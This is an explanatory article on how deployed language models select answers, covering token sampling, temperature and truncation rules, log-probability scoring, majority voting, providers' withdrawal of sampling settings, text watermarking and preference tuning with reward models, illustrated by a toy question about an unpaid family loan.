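# How deployed language models choose their answers: sampling, log-probability scores, preference tuning and filters

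## From a prompt to a delivered answer

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a reply by picking one piece, adding it to the text and estimating again. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different replies, such as a blunt verdict on one occasion and a page of careful advice on another. Several stages of engineering determine which reply reaches the user. Some shape the model months before anyone uses it, while others run in the seconds after the user presses enter. Each stage makes some answers more likely than others, though the stages do not all do so for the same reason.

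### The next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard design, the Transformer. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a table of numbers with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit.

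A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so logits are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, so that they sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect the result. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

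The software then picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of many token probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so engineers usually add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because no probability exceeds one, each further token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

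### One question, four answers

Take an invented case. A user writes: "My brother hasn't repaid the £500 I lent him. Should I cut him off?"

A real model could reply in more ways than anyone could list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> different strings of twenty tokens. In most situations nobody can calculate the full distribution over answers, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, point out in their survey of methods for generating text. So suppose a toy model that can give only four answers, with these (equally invented) numbers:

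| | Gist of the answer | Probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, he is using you" | 0.20 | 12 |
| B | Advice to ask him what happened, and how | 0.30 | 20 |
| C | A refusal to advise | 0.10 | 8 |
| D | "It depends" | 0.40 | 3 |

The figure 0.40 comes from multiplying token probabilities and is not stored anywhere in the model. Suppose that B and D both open with the word "It" and that A and C do not. Then "It" has probability 0.70 as the first token. After "It", "depends" has probability 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. The end marker then follows with certainty, since no other answer begins that way. The product 0.70 × 0.57 × 1 is 0.40, and the sum of the natural logarithms is −0.36 − 0.56 + 0 = −0.92. If the software picks "It" first, the second token determines whether the answer gives advice or is noncommittal.

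### What training fixes

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into logits. The weights then stay the same for every request until the company ships a new version. Xiao and Zhu describe the usual order of training as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then learning from human preferences.

Pretraining maximises the log-probability that the model gives to a very large body of existing text. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. It might follow the question about the brother with an answer, or with three more questions of the same kind if such pages tend to continue that way.

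Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of example answers, given the prompts they respond to. The mathematics is almost the same as in pretraining, except that Xiao and Zhu count only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. Fine-tuning needs far less data. Tens or hundreds of thousands of examples can be enough, and sometimes fewer, whereas pretraining may take trillions of tokens. If the people who write the examples tend to respond to family quarrels the way B does, the probability of B goes up.

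Preference tuning trains a model to maximise the average score its outputs receive from a reward model, which is usually fitted to comparisons between answers. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. The case for this stage is that people find it much easier to say which of several answers they prefer than to write an ideal one. In Xiao and Zhu's illustration, a user asks how to live a more environmentally friendly life, and annotators rank four sampled replies. They put switching to an electric car or a bicycle first, buying from local farms second, owning fewer things third and going off-grid last. The reward model learns only from this ranking, which does not include the annotators' reasons or what a reader went on to do.

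The change of objective matters for the brother. Pretraining and fine-tuning train the model to imitate text that somebody has already written, while preference tuning trains it to produce whatever scores well, including answers that appear in no dataset. Xiao and Zhu count this exploration as an advantage, which it is as long as the score measures something worth having.

Companies now also use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most preference tuning, to teach models to reason. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released that September, describes models that learn this way to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. In that chain of thought, they try different strategies and learn to recognise their mistakes. This training also maximises a score, but the card's short account of it does not name the score.

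### What happens on each request

Once a prompt arrives, the weights are fixed, but a good deal is still open.

**Hidden reasoning.** The chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens that the model produces before the answer. It optimises the answer only indirectly, because training has made the kinds of reasoning that led to high scores more probable. It can still change the odds of an answer a lot, since the model computes the probability of each answer token from everything before it, including the reasoning. The toy model's 0.30 for answer B could be the average over two equally likely chains of thought, with 0.50 after one that dwells on why people fail to repay and 0.10 after one that dwells on the user's anger. The model has already produced one of those chains when the answer starts, so B's probability is then either 0.50 or 0.10. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists reasoning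 effort settings for developers from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, with thinking that is always on. Users may see little of the reasoning. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, returns no thinking text unless the developer requests a summary.

**Sampling.** Plain sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it reproduces the model's own distribution rather than maximising anything. Over many conversations, the toy model would say "it depends" to about 40 users in every 100 and refuse about 10. Developers can use the temperature setting, where the provider still accepts it, to favour likely tokens more or less strongly.

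**Scoring several drafts.** This stage scores a handful of complete answers and delivers the one with the highest score. Welleck and colleagues open with a small program that prompts a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then has it choose the best of the ten. A scorer can evaluate a whole draft, whereas sampling fixes each token before the rest of the answer exists. If the toy model produces D, B and D, a scorer that favours practical advice selects B, even though the model gives D a higher probability. Such a program doesn't need access to logits, so outside developers can build one on top of a closed model, though they also pay for the drafts they discard.

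**Filters.** A filter is meant to block as many rule-breaking answers as possible without blocking many permitted ones. It can stop an answer before the user sees any of it or partway through. Anthropic, for example, has separate billing rules for refusals that arrive before any output and refusals that interrupt it.

These later stages can change how well a deployed model performs even when the weights stay the same. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but Anthropic explains in its June 2026 system card that Fable 5, the version for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, and like Opus 4.8, a different and weaker model, where they do.

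The same caution applies to published safety scores. OpenAI ran its main disallowed-content tests on Astra without system-level safeguards to measure the model's underlying behaviour, so users of the finished product may see different behaviour.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders understand the general process well but know little about the details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of public information. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Some of the drop may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the items were new and the researchers had tightened others, but they also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to share.

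Roughly half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and what each one optimises, fewer than in earlier editions. They disclosed less about their training data. The average score for basic properties of the data, such as size and mix of languages, was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Seven companies listed the capabilities they had optimised for after pretraining.

Companies disclosed more about their rules, averaging 67% on policies for model behaviour, and all of them published which uses they permit and prohibit. Eight described the safety measures they add after pretraining, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well those measures work. Scores were low again for what happens after release, at 25% for data on usage and 29% for impact. An outsider can therefore learn fairly easily what an answer must not contain, but it is much harder to learn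 which examples and comparisons made B likelier than A, or how people fared after reading either.

IBM scored 95, so secrecy on this scale is a choice. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers give a developer more reason to be open.

The index assessed models from the first half of 2025, and newer documents look much the same in what they disclose about training data. OpenAI describes Astra's training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

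Open weights help with part of this, because anyone who downloads a model can read its logits and compute the probability of a given answer to the question about the brother. The weights do not reveal why the model assigns that probability. The training data would help explain it, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that ships the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Mozilla also describes a full release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

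### The missing standard

Better disclosure would tell outsiders how a company selects answers, but not whether it selects the right ones. Welleck and colleagues formalise this difficulty by assuming that the user has some measure of "acceptability", a function *A* that assigns a number to any set of answers. Normalising these numbers gives a target distribution, and the ideal system would produce answers whose distribution is as close to the target as possible. They concede that in practice nobody typically knows how to measure *A*. Engineers instead optimise a stand-in, such as the model's own probability or the score from a reward model.

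The stand-ins rank the four answers differently. D is the most probable, and it is nearly useless. Raters would probably prefer B, though some might prefer A, which takes the user's side. If the provider had a strict rule against advising on family disputes, C would be the only answer sure to comply. All of these judgments can be made as soon as somebody reads the text, and none depends on whether the user gets the £500 back or stays on speaking terms with his brother.

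The answer also affects the brother, who may have lost his job or may have borrowed from half the family with no intention of repaying anyone. Welleck and colleagues define acceptability by what the user finds acceptable, so the brother's interests count only as far as the user cares about them.

By what standard, then, should the people who build and run the model choose one of the four?

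## Choosing what the model finds probable: sampling and log-probability scores

A language model's probabilities rank every answer it could give, and following that ranking is one possible way to choose an answer without raters or rules. Every language-model chatbot does this to some degree, because even the most heavily supervised system starts by picking tokens from the model's distribution.

### The case for the model's own probabilities

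The best argument for trusting these probabilities starts from pretraining. Suppose that after some passage people write token *i* a fraction $p_i$ of the time, and that the model gives it probability $q_i$. The model's average log-probability on such text is

$$\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. It is never negative, so the model's average score in pretraining is highest when its probabilities match the real frequencies, and exaggerating them lowers the score. If a word follows 70% of the time, a model that gives it 0.70 and the only alternative 0.30 scores −0.61 on average. A model that gives it 0.99 scores −1.39, because its score is very low in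 the 30% of cases where the alternative follows.

A model trained this way on trillions of tokens has learned from far more writing than any rater could read. A reward model is trained on much narrower data, the comparisons that one company collected, and training a language model to score well on it can exploit its mistakes. Plain sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't optimize for a score.

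Later training changes what the probabilities mean, but arguably makes the case stronger. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, they reflect whatever the company managed to teach the model about good answers, and no longer estimate how often people write something. Reinforcement learning also works on answers drawn from the model, so a developer who reshapes the distribution afterwards moves away from the behaviour that the company tuned. Consistent with this view, Google "strongly" recommends that developers leave the temperature at 1.0, which leaves the distribution unchanged, in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, posted in November 2025.

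This argument concerns the distribution as a whole and doesn't settle how to choose an answer from it. The software can draw from the distribution at random or look for the single most probable answer, and the two methods produce very different text.

### Picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit at every step:

$$y_t = \arg\max_i s_i$$

In the toy model from the first section, greedy decoding picks "It" (0.70) and then "depends" (0.57), so every user gets answer D. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, counts greedy decoding among the most widely used algorithms despite its crudeness. Its main flaw is that it can miss a good continuation after a less likely first word. In a different model, "Yes" might open 40% of answers and always continue the same way, while "It" opens 60% and leads to three equally likely answers.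 Greedy decoding would start with "It" and produce an answer with probability 0.20, missing the "Yes" answer, which has probability 0.40.

The temperature $\tau$ adjusts plain sampling by dividing every logit before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

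Plain sampling can pick tokens that make no sense in context, because the softmax gives every token at least a little probability. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains many such tokens at any given point. If their probabilities add up to 1% at each step, a 300-token answer has only about a 5% chance of avoiding them all, and a single one can make the rest of the answer worse.

Truncation sampling deals with this by keeping a set *V* of likely tokens, giving the rest zero probability and rescaling what is left. The three common rules differ in how they choose *V*:

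- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability and stops as soon as $\sum_{i \in V} p_i \ge p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction *m* of the highest one, so $V = \{i : p_i \ge m \cdot \max_j p_j\}$.

How much this matters depends on how the probability is spread across tokens. Nearly all of it is on one token after "2 + 2 =", but it may be spread over hundreds after "My favourite animal is the". The numbers below come from two extreme cases.

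| Rule | Tokens kept when one has 0.95 and the rest share 0.05 thinly | Tokens kept when 1,000 have 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 1 | 900 |
| Min-p, *m* = 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Top-k lets in 39 unlikely tokens in the first case and discards 960 equally good ones in the second. Wang and colleagues explain that top-p was developed to fix this problem. Min-p is newer, and its benefits are disputed. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and reported more coherent text at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined that evidence and concluded that it did not show that min-p improved quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

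### What temperature maximises

Developers mostly set these numbers by trial and error. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, argue that the rules are less arbitrary than they look, because each one solves an optimisation problem. Their approach is to choose a whole distribution *q* over the next token before drawing from it. The best *q* maximises

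$$\sum_i q_i s_i - \lambda \sum_i q_i \log q_i \qquad \text{with } \sum_i q_i = 1,\ q_i \ge 0$$

The first sum is the expected logit of the token. The second term, including its minus sign, is $\lambda$ times the entropy of *q*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The value of $\lambda$ determines how much expected logit the software gives up for more entropy.

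The solution takes a few lines. A multiplier $\eta$ enforces the rule that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives

$$s_i - \lambda(1 + \log q_i) = \eta$$

so that $\log q_i = (s_i - \eta)/\lambda - 1$. The terms without *i* are the same for every token, which means that $q_i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i/\lambda}$. Rescaling so that the total is one gives the temperature formula with $\tau = \lambda$. The condition $q_i \ge 0$ takes care of itself: the slope of $q \log q$ plunges to minus infinity near zero, so it always pays to leave every token a little probability.

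With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and $\lambda = 1$, putting all the probability on the top token gives an expected score of 2 and zero entropy, for a total of 2. Equal probabilities give 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The softmax gives 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, the highest total of any distribution.

The other rules follow from small changes. With $\lambda = 0$, the entropy term disappears and the solution is greedy decoding. Top-k and top-p add the constraint $q_i = 0$ for every token outside *V*, and the same derivation then applies to the remaining tokens. Ji and colleagues also replace the entropy term with a penalty on squared probabilities, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i q_i^2$. The penalty's slope stays finite at zero, so it can give tokens zero probability without a separate rule. For the logits above and $\lambda = 2$, it gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

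The derivation shows that temperature sets how much weight spreading probability across options gets relative to the score. A temperature of 1 is special because it is the only setting at which the optimum reproduces the distribution that training produced. The derivation doesn't show developers which temperature to choose, though, and the score in the formula is still the model's own logit. Ji and colleagues are right that "Decoding is not a hack; it is optimisation!", but a procedure can maximise its objective perfectly and still give bad advice.

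### Why whole answers behave differently

If the same settings were applied directly to the four answers, a temperature of 0.5 would square and rescale each probability, raising D's share from 0.40 to 0.53 and almost eliminating C, the refusal. Top-p at 0.8 would keep D, B and A, which have a combined probability of 0.90, and drop C.

Real systems do this one token at a time, which gives different results. In the toy model, the first token is "It" with probability 0.70, A's first token with 0.20 and C's with 0.10. Squaring and rescaling changes these to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. After "It", the same step changes the split between B and D from 0.43 and 0.57 to 0.36 and 0.64.

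| | Original | Temperature 0.5 on whole answers | Temperature 0.5 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "he is using you" | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| B, ask him what happened | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C, refusal | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| D, "it depends" | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

A loses much more under the realistic procedure. Its first token has to compete with B and D combined, since both begin with "It". In general, per-token sampling gives an answer the probability

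$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. The divisor $Z_t$ depends on the path taken so far, whereas sampling over whole answers would use one divisor for all of them. A low temperature thus favours answers that share their opening words with many others, which has nothing to do with whether they are any good.

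Truncation can also give different results when applied to whole answers than when applied token by token. With top-p at 0.8, the two procedures happen to agree in this example. At 0.5, truncation over whole answers keeps both D and B, while per-token truncation keeps only "It" and then only "depends", so every user gets D again.

The order in which the software applies these settings also affects which answers it can choose. In older documentation for its Gemini models, Google described applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature, with defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p. If the software applies top-p at 0.8 to the four whole answers and then temperature at 0.5, it can still choose A. If it applies temperature first, D and B together reach 0.83, so top-p excludes A.

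### Scoring finished answers

A system can also use the probabilities to rank complete answers it has generated. The obvious score is the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. A common alternative divides that sum by the number of tokens.

| | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1.61 | −0.134 |
| B | 20 | −1.20 | −0.060 |
| C | 8 | −2.30 | −0.288 |
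| D | 3 | −0.92 | −0.305 |

D ranks first by the sum, but B ranks first by the average and D ranks last. The average gives the more helpful result here, and it corrects the sum's bias against long answers.

However, averaging favours answers that contain stock phrases, because these are easy to predict. In the toy model, most of B's tokens follow with certainty once the answer is under way, so they raise the average without adding any evidence that B is a good answer. If C were a 60-token refusal, mostly predictable boilerplate about not being a qualified counsellor, and had the same total probability of 0.10, it would average −0.038 and beat B.

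A compromise is to divide the summed log-probability by the length raised to some power between 0 (the plain sum) and 1 (the full average). In the brother example, B overtakes D once the exponent exceeds about 0.14. The model's probabilities don't determine the right exponent, so a developer has to choose it by looking at answers and deciding which length seems right. The exponent therefore reflects a human preference, although it appears to be a purely technical setting.

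Beam search looks for probable answers to score by keeping several partial answers, or beams, at once. At each step it extends all of them, ranks the extensions by total log-probability and keeps the best few. With two beams, it would find the answer starting with "Yes" (probability 0.40) that greedy decoding missed. Wang and colleagues note that beam search generally finds more probable text than greedy decoding but can't guarantee the most probable. They recommend it where output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and consider it a poor fit for dialogue and stories.

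### When the most probable answer is a bad one

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested a long-standing explanation for bad machine translations, that beam search might have missed better ones with a higher probability. The paper used an exact search method guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation of each sentence. For more than half of the sentences, that was the empty string, so beam search had produced usable translations largely because it missed the most probable output.

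An empty translation is the extreme case of "it depends". A long sentence may have thousands of acceptable translations, each with a tiny share of the total probability and each requiring many tokens. The empty output has only one form and requires only the end marker, so it can be the most probable output even when its probability is very small.

Longer text fails in another way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, continue passages from the web. With beam search, it got stuck repeating the same phrases. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to tokens was about 68% for this text, compared with about 8% for what people had written. The paper also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, which explains why the loops don't end. It proposed top-p sampling to prevent this.

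A biased coin helps explain the gap between 68% and 8%. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Nearly all the sequences that do occur have around 60 heads, because there are so many more of them. Human writing similarly includes an unexpected word every so often, so text made only of the most probable words looks as odd as 100 heads in a row.

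These are old models, and a current chatbot is unlikely to give an empty answer to a question about a family loan. The point about probability has held up, though. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still describe deterministic decoding as prone to repetitive and overly predictable text, and they cover newer remedies such as contrastive search, which penalises repetition directly. Variety is less useful when a question has one right answer. Ji and colleagues found that plain sampling was least reliable on their benchmarks at high temperatures, where it was also most varied. That variety can help in a poem, but in a long calculation one unlucky token at any step can make the answer wrong.

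### Votes and confidence

If the trouble is that good answers split their probability among many wordings, one solution is to add the wordings back together. A majority vote draws *n* answers, extracts the conclusion $a_i$ from each and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the conclusion matches and zero otherwise. As *n* grows, the vote settles on the conclusion with the largest total probability over all wordings and lines of reasoning. The vote therefore still selects by the model's probabilities, but it compares conclusions instead of strings.

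Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting among sampled answers raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points over a single greedy answer. This is probably because different lines of correct reasoning can reach the same number, while mistakes tend to produce different ones.

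A plain majority vote gives a careful solution and a muddled one equal weight. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use token probabilities to distinguish them. Their method measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probability distribution is in each stretch of reasoning. It discards drafts with low-confidence stretches and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. They tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 questions of the AIME, an American maths competition, with 512 drafts per question. A single draft was right 91.8% of the time, a plain majority vote 97.0% and the confidence-weighted vote 99.9%. A version that stops generating low-confidence drafts early used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than generating every draft in full.

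Those figures are impressive, although plain voting was already within three points of the maximum score. Using fewer tokens may matter more in practice, since generating 512 complete drafts takes far too much computation for an ordinary conversation.

Changing the sampler can also improve the drafts themselves. Ji and colleagues designed Best-of-K for systems that draw several answers. It adjusts each token distribution so that *K* draws are more likely to cover the good alternatives, with a KL term to keep the result close to the original distribution. They tested it on two of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the maths-specialised model at temperature 0.9 got 53.0% right with plain sampling, 56.2% with top-k and 71.6% with Best-of-K. The model's weights stayed the same, and the extra computation added about a second to a 16-second run.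 Gains at high temperature also reached 14.6 points on a programming benchmark and 6.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because plain sampling does worst at high temperatures and a developer could avoid part of the loss by lowering the temperature.

All of these results come from tasks with checkable answers. The question about the brother is harder to put to a vote because somebody has to decide which answers count as the same, and that decision affects the outcome. If each of the four answers is its own category, D wins with 40% of the votes. If C and D are grouped as "no real advice", that category gets half. More drafts would only make D's win more certain. For advice, the model's training determines which conclusion is most common, and a confident model may be repeating a cliché it has seen thousands of times.

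### The settings that providers have withdrawn

Developers used to be able to set a commercial model's temperature and read back the log-probability of each token with a few lines of code. The main providers no longer offer most of these controls in their newest models.

Anthropic warned developers in October 2026 that setting a custom value for temperature, top-p or top-k can cause Claude Haiku 5.5 to return an error. The restriction began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models.

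*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they offer neither sampling controls nor log-probabilities. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, which lifts the restriction. Developers who tested the preceding generation found log-probabilities unreliable even with reasoning off. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer got a server error from GPT-5.2 whenever they requested two or more alternatives at each position.

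Google recommended the default temperature in November 2025 and deprecated all three sampling settings in July 2026, according to its Gemini API changelog. In its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values. For Gemini 4, it instructs developers to delete the settings from their requests, along with any request for more than one candidate answer. Its stated reason, given for the Gemini 3 models, is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results". Developers who want more consistent output should instead write explicit rules into the system instruction.

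Log-probabilities seem to no longer be available for Google's larger models either. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer posted an error message from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that read "is not supported for this model". Another developer found that the feature still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, as described in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

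Some of these restrictions have a decent technical justification. A reasoning model's log-probability for its visible answer depends on the one chain of thought that preceded it, whereas a developer would want an average over possible chains. A temperature that suits the final answer may also ruin a long chain of reasoning. However, Google's wording is vaguer than it sounds. A model produces only logits, so Google's software must turn them into tokens, and developers no longer have a setting they can use to find out how.

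Outside developers can still use majority voting under these restrictions, though on Gemini 4 each draft now takes a separate request. But ranking by confidence requires token probabilities, which remain available to the provider and to anyone running an open-weight model.

Outside testers could also use token probabilities to compute, in a single pass, how likely a model without hidden reasoning is to give a particular harmful answer. Without the probabilities, they have to sample repeatedly and count how often the answer appears. They need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries.

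### A watermark in the random numbers

Regulators gained some control over sampling while developers were losing it. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic does this for text by changing how the software picks tokens. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which either "overcast" or "grey" could follow. Normally a random number decides between them, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text fits the pattern.

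Anthropic traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose version is simple enough to write down. The key and the preceding words generate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

If the numbers behave like random ones, token *i* is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$, as in plain sampling. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.7 and is assigned the number 0.5, while "overcast" has probability 0.3 and is assigned 0.8. Their values are $0.5^{1/0.7} \approx 0.37$ and $0.8^{1/0.3} \approx 0.48$, so "overcast" is chosen this time.

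A detector recomputes the numbers for the words in a text. They average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because marking favors tokens with large numbers. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word's number averages 0.67. When one word is nearly certain, the model chooses it whatever its number is, so that word gives no evidence of marking. Claude uses a variant from Google DeepMind called SynthID-Text, which selects tokens through a knockout tournament, but the signal comes from the same source.

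This explains most of the watermark's limits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word fits, so factual passages carry less of the signal. Computer code also carries less. Short texts may not contain enough choices for reliable detection, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, but gives no figures. It cites stronger evidence from Google DeepMind, which served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That fits the mathematics, since this type of watermark preserves the probability of each token at each step.

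Protecting the watermark is at best part of the reason providers locked the sampling settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that on several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. But OpenRouter was already listing the settings as removed from Opus 4.7 in June 2026, before the EU duty applied.

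The watermark does little for the people who ask for the text, and it may cause trouble for some of them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own releases could end up with releases that carry an AI signature. Two days later, in its explanation of the method, Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves few of Claude's own word choices to mark, but confirmed that translations do carry the watermark. A detector also cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

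It mainly serves people who come across the text later. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses with their own legal duties. Suppose the user in the running example has Claude draft a three-line message to his brother about the £500 loan. The brother may well want to know whether a machine wrote it, but he can't run the detector, and the message is probably too short for the detector to work on.

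## Choosing what raters prefer: preference tuning and best-of-n

Someone who asks whether to cut off a brother over £500 probably couldn't list in advance what a good reply would contain, but they could usually say which of two replies they preferred. Preference tuning relies on this ability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. There is no correct poem to check them against, but most readers can pick a favourite in under a minute.

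This is a good reason to trust raters' choices over the model's own probabilities, which rank "it depends" first. A rater can weigh accuracy, tact, length and tone together without working out how much each one counts. Because raters only have to recognise a good answer rather than write one, training on their choices can make a model's answers better than the human-written examples it was trained on. Comparisons also avoid the inconsistency of marks out of ten, where one rater may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five, even if both prefer B to D.

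### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect preferences by showing a rater a prompt with two or more candidate responses and recording the rater's choice. Ideally, the responses come from a recent version of the model being trained, so that the comparisons cover the kind of text it currently writes. Lambert estimates that doing this well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of their human preference data together with their collection methods.

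A training algorithm needs a number to maximise, and a list of choices doesn't supply one. Most developers get it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s. It gives each answer a score *r* and converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

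Suppose raters' choices among four answers about the brother fit these invented scores: 2.0 for A ("he is using you"), 1.5 for B (ask him what happened), 0 for D ("it depends") and −1.0 for C (the refusal). With these scores, raters slightly prefer an answer that takes the user's side to one that gives practical advice. The formula predicts that 62% of them prefer A to B, 82% B to D and 73% D to C.

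A reward model extends these scores to answers that nobody has rated. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final vector into a single number. For each comparison between a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. A gap of 0.5 in favour of the chosen answer lowers it to 0.47, and the same gap in favour of the rejected answer raises it to 0.97. If 62 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is log(62/38), or about 0.49. The reward model therefore learns which answer most raters preferred and roughly how large the majority was.

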